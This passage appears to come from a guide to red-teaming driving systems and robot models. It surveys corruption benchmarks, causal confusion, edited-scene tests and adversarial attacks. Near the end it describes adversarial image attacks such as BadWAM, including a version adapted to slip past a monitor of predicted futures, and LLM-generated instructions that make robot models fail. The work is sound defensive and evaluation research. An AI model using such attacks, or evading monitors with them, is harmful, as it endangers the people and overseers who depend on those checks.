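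*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to LiDAR with 27 corruptions. Its library, 3D-Corruptions-AD, produced KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which are disturbed versions of three public collections of recorded drives. MultiCorrupt focused on detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data. PerturbationDrive, which Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco released with their 2025 study, can also disturb the camera images in a running simulator, so that the errors affect where the car goes. 3D-Corruptions-AD and MultiCorrupt are still in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results on the 27 corruptions, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports results on MultiCorrupt.

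Because the libraries are public, developers can train on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, since their benchmark is meant to measure how a network copes with corruptions it hasn't seen. But developers have a good reason to do it, because Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) found that training on perturbed images improves how driving systems perform in unfamiliar conditions. A red team can use a public library to compare its results with other people's, but it still needs the secret part of the suite.

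### Results on recent models

In 2024, Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five fusion models, which kept between 80% and 87% of their clean detection score on average. The spread was wider in fog, from 58% for DeepInteraction to 81% for CMT. The team attributes CMT's lead partly to its training, which sometimes left out one sensor's data. DeepInteraction mixes the two sensors' data early and gives them equal weight, so noise in either one can spoil the result.

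More recent models lose less on average, at least in their developers' own tests. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a mean average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 74.9 on clean data and 68.5 across the corruptions of nuScenes-C, a loss of 8.5%. This loss isn't directly comparable with MultiCorrupt's because the two benchmarks use different corruptions and scores. With gaps in the point cloud or crosstalk between scanners, the model kept more than 99% of its score.

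The average also hides a large loss on one corruption, which disturbs the correction for the vehicle's own movement during a laser scan. On this corruption, MambaFusion beat an earlier model, RoboFusion, by 9.1 points, which the paper describes as a 21.7% gain. If that percentage is relative to RoboFusion's score, MambaFusion scored only about 51, 24 points below its clean result. This would fit Dong and colleagues' finding that corruptions involving motion did the most damage to every model they tested.

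MambaFusion was 1.7 points better than RoboFusion in rain but 1.9 points worse in snow. The paper's explanation is that snow degrades both sensors, so neither can make up for the other.

In their 2026 study, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco drove a real car under perturbation and also tested two single-sensor systems on recorded data. The LiDAR system kept 97% of its detections under motion blur, 75% when it lost beams and 38% when the team narrowed the scanner's field of view. Some of that last loss is unavoidable, because the scanner can't detect cars in the part of the scene it no longer covers. For the camera system, snowflakes on the lens caused the largest average steering error. Both systems are simpler than MambaFusion. The camera system is a small network that outputs steering commands, and the LiDAR system groups nearby points into objects without a neural network.

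### Is severity 3 of fog as bad as severity 3 of blur?

In MultiCorrupt, severity 3 means 50 metres' visibility for fog and a jitter of 0.13 for motion blur, but nothing ensures that these are equally severe. If a van loses 20 points in the fog and 10 in the blur, it may be worse at handling fog, or the fog setting may be harsher. An average score over all the perturbations also depends on the chosen severities, so anyone could raise it by adding mild levels.

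Libraries simulate the same hazard differently. On the same recording, the LiDAR system kept on average 77% of its detections with the simple survival rule, 88% with MultiCorrupt's fog and 95% with the fog from 3D-Corruptions-AD.

Physical units solve part of the problem. "Fog with 100 metres' visibility" means the same thing to the red team, the developer and local meteorologists. It still can't be compared with a degree of misalignment, but the team could choose severities that are equally rare. If the city has ten hours a year of fog with visibility below 100 metres and ten hours a year of rain above 8 millimetres an hour, the two conditions would get the same severity level.

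Testers can also match severities by what people can cope with. For PerturbationDrive's static effects, three assessors increased each one until they could no longer confidently tell from the image what a driver should do. The team set the maximum just below that level and divided the range into five equal steps, so a person could only just drive at severity 5 of either fog or blur. On this scale, the camera network's mean squared steering error averaged 0.48 in fog and 0.07 with motion blur, which suggests that, relative to people, the network handles fog worse than motion blur.

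This calibration is fairly rough. It matches only the top of the scale, and equal steps in a blur setting needn't be equal steps in difficulty. It also relies on only three people looking at images. A stronger experiment would have drivers perform the task at each level, and set the severities where they get, say, 95%, 85% and 70% of decisions right. PerturbationDrive's moving effects, such as falling snow, use a different scale, from 20% to 100% opacity, so severity 5 doesn't have one meaning even within this tool. The method also doesn't carry over easily to LiDAR, because people don't drive by looking at point clouds.

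Teams can also use a reference system to judge how severe each perturbation is. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier, before averaging them into a mean corruption error. Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 perturbations by how badly they affected one driving network in 2,450 simulated runs. This puts all the perturbations on one scale, but one that the reference system handles badly will look severe even for systems that handle it well.

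Panwar and colleagues' results suggest that two perturbations shouldn't be considered equal just because a formula for image similarity shows that they change the image by the same amount. Two standard similarity measures were poor predictors of how much a fog-removal program helped the detector.

### Several disturbances at once

Bad conditions tend to occur together. Suppose fog lowers the van's score by 4 points and a dead camera lowers it by 3, but both together lower it by 15. Separate tests would have led the team to expect a drop of about 7. The other 8 points are lost because the LiDAR normally compensates for a missing camera but can't in fog.

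The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs, or 405 conditions if each perturbation has three severities. The team can start with pairs that share a cause, such as fog and a wet lens, or a shaking camera and a misaligned scanner after the vehicle hits a pothole.

The perturbations must also represent the same event for every sensor. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) describes tests that corrupt all six cameras while the LiDAR stays clean, and the reverse. This helps show which sensor a model depends on, but fog could not physically affect only one of them. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies snow, fog and motion blur to both sensors at the same severity level. This is more realistic, but its camera and LiDAR corruptions come from different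 libraries, so level 2 fog in one may not match level 2 fog in the other. MultiCorrupt and Mohamed and Huang's program avoid this by using a shared visibility setting for both sensors.

### Filters and generated weather

All the weather described so far comes from hand-written filters, where someone chose a formula and its settings. A team can instead train a neural network on photographs of real bad weather and have it repaint clear images. The network may reproduce details that the filter's author forgot, such as the shine of a wet road. But it usually has no setting for visibility, and it may also change parts of the image that have nothing to do with the weather.

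CycleGAN learns to convert images from the style of one collection to the style of another without matched pairs. Mohamed and Huang note that real foggy streets tend to have fewer vehicles and pedestrians. A generator trained on such photographs could learn to remove people as well as add fog. If it removes a pedestrian from a crossing but her label remains, the detector is penalized for correctly reporting that the crossing is empty.

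Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) considered two kinds of image generator and excluded both. CycleGAN works only on images like those it was trained on, and style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, often distorted textures and colours too much. Newer generators make more convincing images, but their errors could be harder to notice, because a pedestrian can be removed without leaving a visible flaw.

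The team can check for this by asking people who haven't seen the originals to mark every road user in the generated images, then comparing their marks with the labels. Asking which image looks better is not enough. In Mohamed and Huang's study, people preferred the new fog to an older filter's in 93% of 440 comparisons. That is good evidence that the new fog looks more realistic, but not that detectors will fail in it as they would in real fog.

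Filters are better for measuring degradation, because the team knows the severity and can be fairly sure that everyone is still in the image. Generated weather is more useful for finding failures that nobody thought to write a filter for. The team can then inspect each failure by hand before attributing it to the van.

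## Changing the content of the scene or the task

A red team can also change the scene or the task instead of interfering with the sensors. It can move a parked lorry, replace a pedestrian with a deer, reword a robot's instructions, or shift an object while the robot is on its way to pick it up. DARPA's "semantic variations" for ANSR were changes of this kind. These tests take more work than adding fog, because the team has to decide what the right behaviour is for every new scene, but the team can learn which features of a scene the system responds to.

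### How a system learns the wrong cue

Many driving systems and robots learn by imitation. Developers record an expert doing the task and train a network to predict the expert's actions from the sensor data. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe how this can go wrong. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, which show the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, but the dashboard is covered in the second network's images.

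Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the first network can predict most of it by copying the light. This fails on the road because the light comes on only when the network brakes, and the network brakes only when the light is on. The second network has less information, but it has to learn to brake for pedestrians, so it drives better.

Developers can easily miss this mistake because they usually check a network on recordings kept out of training, and the light comes on at the right moments in those recordings too. Confused systems therefore have a low error in open loop but perform poorly in closed loop, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

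De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. The network that received the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings, but it played worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had added this cue by hand to a simplified environment. In driving, a network that receives the last few seconds of data can often work out the previous action without an added cue and repeat it.

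De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which another group trained two otherwise identical networks and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted held-out driving better. When it drove in the game, however, it covered about half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

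To find out whether a cue matters, a tester has to set it directly. The expert nearly always brakes in recordings where the light is on, so in the notation of causal inference, p(brake | light on) is close to 1. By contrast, p(brake | do(light on)) is how often the expert would brake if someone switched the light on regardless of the traffic. This equals the expert's usual braking rate, because the light doesn't influence the expert. De Haan and colleagues used such interventions to train better networks, and a red team can use them to test a finished system.

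### A two-by-two test

Suppose the delivery van is following a car and should brake when the gap ahead closes. In the training data, closing gaps and lit brake lights nearly always occurred together. Braking by the driver ahead caused both, so it is a confounder in the statistical sense.

The team can separate the two cues. A car with broken bulbs slows down without lights, and a driver who rests a foot on the pedal shows lights without slowing much. The team runs each of the four combinations 100 times and counts how often the van brakes. These numbers are invented:

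| | Brake lights lit | Brake lights unlit | Effect of the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closing | 98 | 61 | 37 points |
| Gap not closing | 34 | 2 | 32 points |
| Effect of the gap | 64 points | 59 points | |

The brake lights vary only across each row, and the gap varies only down each column. On average, a closing gap raises the van's probability of braking by 61.5 percentage points, and lit brake lights raise it by 34.5. The van therefore responds mostly to the gap, but it relies far too much on the lights. It fails to brake for 39 of the 100 cars that are closing without lit brake lights.

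The lights have about the same effect whether or not the gap is closing. The difference between the two effects, 37 − 32 = 5 points, is called the interaction, and with 100 runs per cell it could easily be due to chance. If the lights had added 37 points when the gap was closing and nothing otherwise, the van would have been using them only to confirm a closing gap.

If the team had changed both cues at once, braking would have dropped from 98 to 2, but a van that responded only to the gap or only to the lights could also produce this result. An ordinary test set has the same problem because it consists almost entirely of these two cells. The van would make the right decision 98% of the time on such a set.

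The 34 cases of needless braking are harder to judge, because a careful driver may slow down when the brake lights ahead come on, even before the gap closes. The team should decide beforehand how much braking counts as needless.

Testing every combination of cues soon becomes impractical, so most teams change one thing at a time and compare each changed scene with the original.

### Edited driving scenes

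In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz tested a planner that receives a list of the true positions of nearby objects from the driving simulator CARLA, so no failure could be due to perception. They could edit this list directly. When they moved a construction site from the vehicle's side of the road to the opposite lane, the planner still steered around it as if it blocked the way. When they put the site back and removed its cones, leaving only the large warning sign, the planner drove straight at the sign because it had learned to react to the cones.

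The same planner also used the car's angle as a cue, much like the dashboard light. The rule-based expert that produced its training data pulled out to overtake only when the oncoming lane was clear, so in that data a car that had already turned slightly always had a clear road. The researchers turned the car by hand in four scenarios with oncoming traffic. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed abruptly rose to normal driving speed.

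The same three researchers later used such edits to build *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single deliberate change. The success rates of seven learned driving models were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones, a drop of about 15 percentage points.

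The individual scenarios are more informative than this average. Each has a score out of 100 that combines success rate and driving quality. Removing the cones from a construction site lowered PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. Another model, TransFuser++, fell from 33 to 0 when the warning sign was missing, so the two models had learned different shortcuts for the same hazard. A wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road, lowered the four best models' scores from about 100 to 0. One of these models had a laser scanner, which should have detected a flat surface.

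Object shape also mattered. When animals replaced pedestrians, two models reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. A search algorithm could vary the shapes automatically instead of relying on a list of animals. The four best models coped with many unfamiliar scenarios, and their performance fell by only 7% on average when they had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar. It fell by 54% when they needed an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

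### Moving the object

Similar tests exist for robot arms. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny differences in where the objects start.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of these tasks and tested ten models. Three of the changes concern the camera view, the lighting and image noise. The other four had these effects on the success rates of some of the models:

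| Model | Nominal | New background | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded | Arm starts in a new pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 6.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 34.3% | 71.8% | 50.3% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 14.5% | 39.4% | 44.2% | 30.2% |

The column for added or moved objects combines two changes, which Fei and colleagues then tested separately. Five models, including π0 and UniVLA, did only slightly worse when the scene contained extra objects, but success fell sharply when the target was moved. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised positions.

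A model could also fail because it can't control the arm well in a new part of the table. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) present better evidence for memorisation in *LIBERO-PRO*. They removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was meant to pick up, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. In tests with 50 attempts per task, success rates fell from more than 90% on the original tasks to nearly zero when objects were moved, although π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks.

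Two changes together can also lower success more than their separate effects would. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each condition, and found consistently negative interactions. An interaction is negative when s₀ × s₁₂ is less than s₁ × s₂, where s₀ is the nominal success rate, s₁ and s₂ are the rates under each change alone, and s₁₂ is the rate under both. For example, if a robot always succeeds in the nominal condition, 80% of the time with a moved object and 90% with a new light, it would succeed 72% of the time with both changes if their effects were independent. Any lower rate counts as a negative interaction.

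Newer models do better on some of these tests. On the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 32% of tasks with a new starting pose, while a model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 66%. On reworded instructions, the newer model scored 80%, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a method that helps with visual changes but leaves weaknesses to changes in language and starting pose.

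In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 93,800 trials on seven models and matched every perturbed trial to an unperturbed one with the same task, random seed and success check. On average, the models kept 78% of their unperturbed success rate when the scene contained distracting objects and 70% when the objects moved differently.

### Rewording the instruction

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction reduced performance less than most other changes, but two further tests of OpenVLA-OFT suggest that this is not because the model understands language well. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate barely changed on one group of tasks. They then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

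A robot that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only paraphrases them. The red team therefore also needs rewordings that should change the robot's action.

At least some of these models respond to language. When Chen and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT distracting instructions, it kept less than 1% of its nominal success, even at the mildest setting, which could not have happened if it made no use of the text. Perhaps OpenVLA-OFT needs the text to look familiar but uses little of its meaning.

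In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) automated the search for difficult wording. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short task description, such as "open drawer", and asked for challenging instructions. Their program generated five sets of instructions, kept the most varied set and had the robot attempt each instruction in it. The instructions the robot failed to carry out became examples in the next request to GPT-4o.

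A robot model called 3D-Diffuser succeeded on 90% of the original instructions in the CALVIN benchmark, but only 53% of the new ones. In another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. The larger OpenVLA model's success rate at picking up a Coke can fell from 76% to 31%. The CALVIN instructions found by the search also caused frequent failures in another model, GR-1, so 3D-Diffuser and GR-1 share at least some weaknesses.

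Where GPT-4o imitated earlier failures, the success rate is lower than ordinary users would see. This doesn't affect the RLBench and Coke can results, which came from GPT-4o's first attempts. But even those attempts were meant to be difficult, and most people would probably just ask the robot to pick up the can.

### Errors in the middle of the task

The team can also interfere while the robot is working. In *ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid robot fetches and clears away objects in operating rooms after surgery. A wall camera and a camera on the robot's head supply a shared list of objects and their positions. A language model plans from this list by choosing skills, such as walking to an object or picking it up. If a skill fails, the model receives an updated list and can retry or make a new plan. In a second version of the system, the trial ends the first time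 a skill reports a failure.

In half the trials, the researchers injected one of three errors. The robot stopped 1 to 2 metres short of its target, the target moved at least half a metre without an update to the list, or the first grasp was off by 5 to 8 centimetres. Both versions faced the same layouts and errors:

| | No injected error | Injected error |
|---|---|---|
| With retries and replanning | 50 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
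| Without | 28 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Retries and replanning saved 22 trials when nobody interfered and 26 when somebody did. The robot often makes mistakes on its own, and the ability to recover helps with those almost as much as with the injected ones. The difference is much larger as a share of nominal success, since the full system kept 62% under interference and the version without them kept 18%.

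The full system recovered in 15 of 24 trials with navigation errors and 11 of 18 with moved objects, but in only 5 of 18 with bad grasps. The poor recovery from bad grasps is surprising because the second grasp no longer had the offset. The first attempt may have knocked the object into an awkward position. The experiment also can't separate the effect of retrying from that of replanning, since the second version of the system lacked both. Testing a third version that could only retry would have separated them.

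Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a physical robot, which disposed of a bottle in 14 of 20 trials. They moved the bin during some additional runs and report that the robot sometimes adapted, but they give no success rate for these runs.

### A fair test or a different task?

A developer might object that moving the bottle creates a new task, because the robot was trained to pick it up from only one spot. As with the van in snow, whether this objection holds depends on what the developer claimed. If the developer claimed that the robot picks up salad dressing when told to, the test is fair and a score of zero is a very bad result.

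Some tests change the goal itself. Zhou and colleagues put these in a separate category from changes to the objects, positions, wording or background. That seems right, because failing to learn a new task is different from losing the ability to do an old one. Their test with the missing bottle is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't count toward a success rate, since no robot could have succeeded.

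Other tests are unfair by accident. Karnik and colleagues generated the instruction "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" for the task of pushing something into a drawer. The robot succeeded 7% of the time, but a robot that obeyed the instruction would have failed. The researchers required every instruction to be feasible but relied on GPT-4o to ensure this.

Chen and colleagues include ambiguous instructions but keep the original success check. Suppose the scene contains two bowls and the instruction no longer specifies which one to move. A person would have to guess or ask, but a robot that had memorised the original task would pick the right bowl and pass, even though the test should expose memorisation.

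The best safeguard against setting an impossible task is to have a competent human or a reference planner attempt the changed task first. For Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based planner to handle the new scenarios. It succeeded on 97.0% of the normal routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so nearly all the changed routes were possible to drive. The success rate of PlanT 2.0, which also receives true object positions, fell from 85% to 58%.

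This check has limits. The reference planner receives perfect information, so its success doesn't show that a camera-based system had enough information to succeed. The planner's developers also wrote its rules with the new scenarios in mind. LIBERO-Plus has a weaker safeguard. According to *See What Matters* (2026), it sorts tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models solve them. The hardest level presumably contains tasks that none of the four solved, and some of those could be impossible.

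A person could operate a robot arm remotely, using only the robot's camera images, the same instruction and the same time limit. The person should attempt both the original and the changed task. If the person also succeeds less often on the changed task, part of the robot's loss comes from the task being harder, and the team has to allow for this when it calculates the degradation. To check an instruction, it may be enough to show several people the picture and the wording, without the name of the task, and ask them what the robot should do. If they disagree, the team should drop the instruction.

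The team also needs to look at how the system failed. When Gerstenecker and colleagues partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, one model's rate of stopping violations rose from 6% to 33%. The model still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which the simulator counted as a violation.

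## Perturbations optimised by an attacker

Unlike fog, an attacker can target the van's specific weaknesses. With a copy of a detector, or just the ability to query it, a program can compute a faint pattern that makes the detector miss a stop sign that people still see clearly. Random noise of the same strength might never do so. A van can therefore pass every test in a weather suite and still be easy to attack.

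### The worst case within an allowed set

Let S(δ) be the share of tasks the system completes under a perturbation δ. Let Δ be the allowed set, which contains every perturbation that the attacker may use. The system's worst-case performance is

R = min S(δ), over all δ in Δ

Nobody can try every member of Δ, and counting completed tasks is slow. Attack programs therefore usually maximise a substitute called the loss, which they can compute from the system's outputs after each small change. For a stop sign, the loss could be the drop in the detector's confidence that the sign is there. The substitute is imperfect because the detector may miss the sign only in frames that don't affect whether the van stops.

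The result depends heavily on the allowed set. For digital images, researchers often let each pixel change by at most a fixed amount, ε. If ε is 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 can take any value from 112 to 128. For a sticker, the set might contain every printable pattern that covers at most a fifth of the sign. A sticker can turn a white pixel black, which the pixel limit forbids, but it can't alter the rest of the street. A van that withstands one of these attacks may fail under the other. With no limits, the attacker could black out the camera, and every system would score zero.

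The threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, should justify the choice of perturbation set. A vandal with a printer can add a sticker but knows little about the van's network. Someone who has broken into the van's computer can alter every pixel, but could probably do more damage in other ways. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), which announced a programme on defending machine learning, also asked for explicit limits on time and computing power, because attack researchers often assumed that both were unlimited.

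### An attack on a robot's camera images

In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked world-action models, which learn both to predict how a scene will change and to move a robot's arm. Some of these models output the predicted future, which developers hope to check for danger before the robot moves.

The assumed attacker can intercept each camera image, send altered versions to the model, read the movements it proposes, and deliver the most damaging version in place of the original. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights and can't change the instruction or the scene. Each pixel may change by about 8 brightness levels out of 255. All the tests ran in simulation.

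On the LIBERO tasks, a model that outputs only actions succeeded in 96.5% of trials without the attack and 43.1% with it. The success rates of two models that also predict the future fell from 98.1% to 61.5% and from 98.4% to 66.1%. On RoboTwin, another set of simulated tasks, the three models' success rates fell by between 7 and 18 percentage points.

Li and colleagues ran each of the 40 LIBERO tasks 20 times to check that the attack's effect didn't come from a few unlucky runs. As they averaged over more trials, the attacked action-only model's success rate stayed at around 0.40 to 0.43, while the same model without the attack stayed close to 1.0. They call this measure "pass@k", but they use it for the share of the first k attempts that succeeded, rather than the usual chance of at least one success in k attempts. The flat curve therefore shows that the average is stable, but not that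 retrying is useless. On 42.5% of the tasks, however, the attacked model succeeded at most a quarter of the time.

An attack can only show how much damage one particular perturbation does. If the most harmful one that the team found leaves the success rate at 61.5%, then R is 61.5% or lower, apart from sampling error. The result is therefore an upper bound on robustness. Li and colleagues' results for one of the models that predict the future show how loose such a bound can be:

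| Perturbation, with the same limit per pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.1% |
| Random noise | 71.0% |
| Search that uses only the model's outputs | 61.5% |
| Search that also uses the model's weights | 49.2% |

A team that tried only random noise would have reported a bound of 71%. Even 49.2% is probably not the worst case, because the search with the weights computed only one pattern, at the start of each trial, whereas the search without them computed a new pattern every time the robot planned its next movements. An attacker who used the weights to compute a new pattern at each planning step could presumably do more damage.

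The table also shows that the model lost 27 points with random noise alone, compared with 37 under the output-only attack. Much of the weakness is therefore ordinary sensitivity to noise, which a sensor suite could have found without an attacker.

The attack would also be hard to carry out on a real robot. Li and colleagues don't claim that a printed pattern would work. For the model in the table, computing each perturbation took 3 to 29 seconds, depending on the number of queries, although the prototype spent some of that time collecting statistics. An attacker can pause a simulator for that long, but a real robot would have to stand still.

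### When a weak attack flatters a defence

An upper bound is misleading if people read it as the true value. Suppose a developer adds a defence, repeats an old attack, finds that accuracy is still high and announces that the system is robust. Accuracy may be high only because the old attack works poorly against the new defence.

GARD, which DARPA planned to run for four years, tried to put such tests on a better footing. A contractor that DARPA chose to develop defences could not also build the testbed. DARPA's main measure of a defence was

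(M − P) / (N − P)

N is the accuracy without an attack, P is the accuracy under attack without the defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the defence. The ratio is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores, and DARPA wanted it to exceed 0.95 by the last phase. The announcement also lists the difference N − M, the loss that remains with the defence, but warns that people could game it with a weak attack. A weak attack leaves only a small loss even when the defence does nothing.

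The ratio has a similar weakness. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time without an attack and 10% of the time under a strong one. The developer adds a filter that smooths each image, and accuracy under the same attack patterns rises to 82%. The filter has recovered 72 of the 80 percentage points lost, so the ratio is 0.9. An evaluator then computes new patterns for the filter and the classifier together, and accuracy falls to 18%. The same filter now recovers only 8 of the 80 points, and the ratio is 0.1.

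This is why evaluators adapt the attack to the defence. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, include the defence when computing the attack, and target whatever it relies on. They also check that the attack beats random noise, does at least as well with more access or computing time, and reduces the system's success to almost nothing when the limit on the perturbation is generous enough. An attack that fails these checks is probably broken, so a high score against it is weak evidence for the defence. BadWAM passes these checks. When Li and colleagues roughly tripled the limit per pixel, success fell to zero for both models that predict the future.

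For GARD, DARPA relied on published attacks and did not allow its contractors to invent new ones. The testbed's builders had to add attacks as they were published and adapt them to each test scenario. A defence could still score well because nobody had yet published an attack that would break it.

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the programme's tools to other researchers. The testbed, Armory, tests defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios that researchers can modify. Most of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD. The release also included a dataset for testing printed patterns and a collection of defences from Google Research that were known to be broken, for people to practise finding the faults. These broken defences serve much the same purpose as the fault that developers plant to check a red team's skill.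 According to DARPA, researchers often believed that a defence worked against a wide range of attacks, then discovered that it failed after minor changes.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a test that stopped too early. The team defended an image classifier by shuffling the pixels of every image in a way that an enemy would find hard to copy. The attacks became much less effective, but the classifier's own accuracy also fell by 20%. The team did not establish what would happen once the enemy learned of the defence, so the result applies only to an enemy who can't reproduce the shuffling.

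Li and colleagues adapted their BadWAM attack to a possible defence, a monitor that checks the future predicted by the robot's model. The new version aimed to change the robot's movements while leaving the prediction alone. It did almost as much damage as the original, with success rates of 63.0% and 67.0% for the two models that predict the future. But on average it shifted the predicted future only 7% less than the original did, and the researchers didn't test a monitor, so we don't know whether one that catches the original attack would miss this one.

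### What a proof can guarantee

A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that covers every perturbation in the allowed set. Methods that provide such a proof are called certified.

Suppose a classifier scores "stop sign" 0.6 higher than any other label, and an analysis of the network proves that this lead shrinks by at most 0.1 for each brightness level that pixels are allowed to change. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 5 levels, the lead stays at 0.1 or more, so no attack within that limit can change the classifier's answer.

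Suppose the proof works for 620 of 1,000 test images, and the best known attack leaves 700 of them correctly labelled. The worst-case accuracy on these images is then between 62% and 70%. Better attacks would lower the upper figure, and tighter proofs would raise the lower one. The proof may fail for some images whose predicted label no attack could change, because the analysis usually needs cautious assumptions to be computable.

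The guarantee covers only the changes that the proof describes. A proof for changes of up to 5 brightness levels doesn't cover a sticker, a rotated sign, fog or a deer where the training data had pedestrians. DARPA made a similar criticism of adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images. This protects the network against changes that are small by one chosen measure, but other kinds of change still cause errors. Adversarial training also doesn't normally come with a proof.

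Even for perturbations within its set, the certificate applies only to the particular images tested, not to new images from the van's camera. It also usually covers only the label on a single image, and a correct label doesn't guarantee that the van brakes in time. A red team should therefore ask exactly which perturbations are in the set before it accepts the word "certified" in an assurance case. It can then focus on perturbations outside that set.

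### Patterns that have to work outdoors

An attacker who prints a pattern has to choose it in advance, and then it has to work in every frame that matters. A sign 40 metres away is only a quarter as wide in the image as it is at 10 metres, and the camera sees it from a different angle as the van approaches. Sunlight, shadow and the printer's ink also change the colours. If p is the pattern and t is one combination of distance, angle and lighting, the attacker's problem is roughly

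max average of L(p, t) over the conditions t, for all printable p

where L is the loss. A high average can hide a condition in which the pattern fails completely, and the van may need only that one to find the sign.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied this problem in a scenario where an enemy tries to hide a valuable vehicle from aerial surveillance. They began with a digital attack on a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18%. Not knowing the system therefore hindered the attacker only slightly, although the researchers caution that the classifier and its images were very simple.

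They then moved to a desert site with a Jeep, a drone and printed patches designed with full knowledge of three detectors. On digital images, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the drone video, they confused the detectors at low altitude, for instance by making one Jeep appear as two objects. Above about 30 metres they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimates that a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work at the distances of real military surveillance.

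The RAND team concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the military than academic research implies. This is convincing for drones at high altitude. The team calculates that even a patch that worked in 99% of frames would leave a moving vehicle visible every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent between frames. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the failures might come in clusters with long gaps between them, which would make the vehicle harder to follow.

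The team also placed simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. Such reflectors are cheap and need no computed pattern. They lowered the detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining the detector on such images brought the score back to 56. A red team should also test crude methods like this, since a real enemy would probably try them first.

Two of the three detectors in the RAND study weren't designed for desert scenes, and the team didn't test decoys, which are meant to make a system report something that isn't there. The team also excluded attackers who alter the image inside the computer, reasoning that anyone with that access could launch more destructive attacks. BadWAM assumes this access, so for a red team that accepts RAND's reasoning, it is much more useful for measuring the model's weakness than for predicting what attackers will do.

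### Do hidden stop signs matter?

A car passes close to the signs it has to obey, so altitude doesn't protect it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would make a car run them. They printed the signs, filmed them from the driving lane from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign in each stretch of road. They then reproduced those detection rates in a simulator, where a car with a tracker, planner and controller approached the stop sign 10 times at each of three speeds between 40 and 56 km/h.

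The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, and the strongest reached 71.2%, but none made the car cross the stop line. The tracker drops a sign only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames, and the attacks worked poorly at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the detectors found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames.

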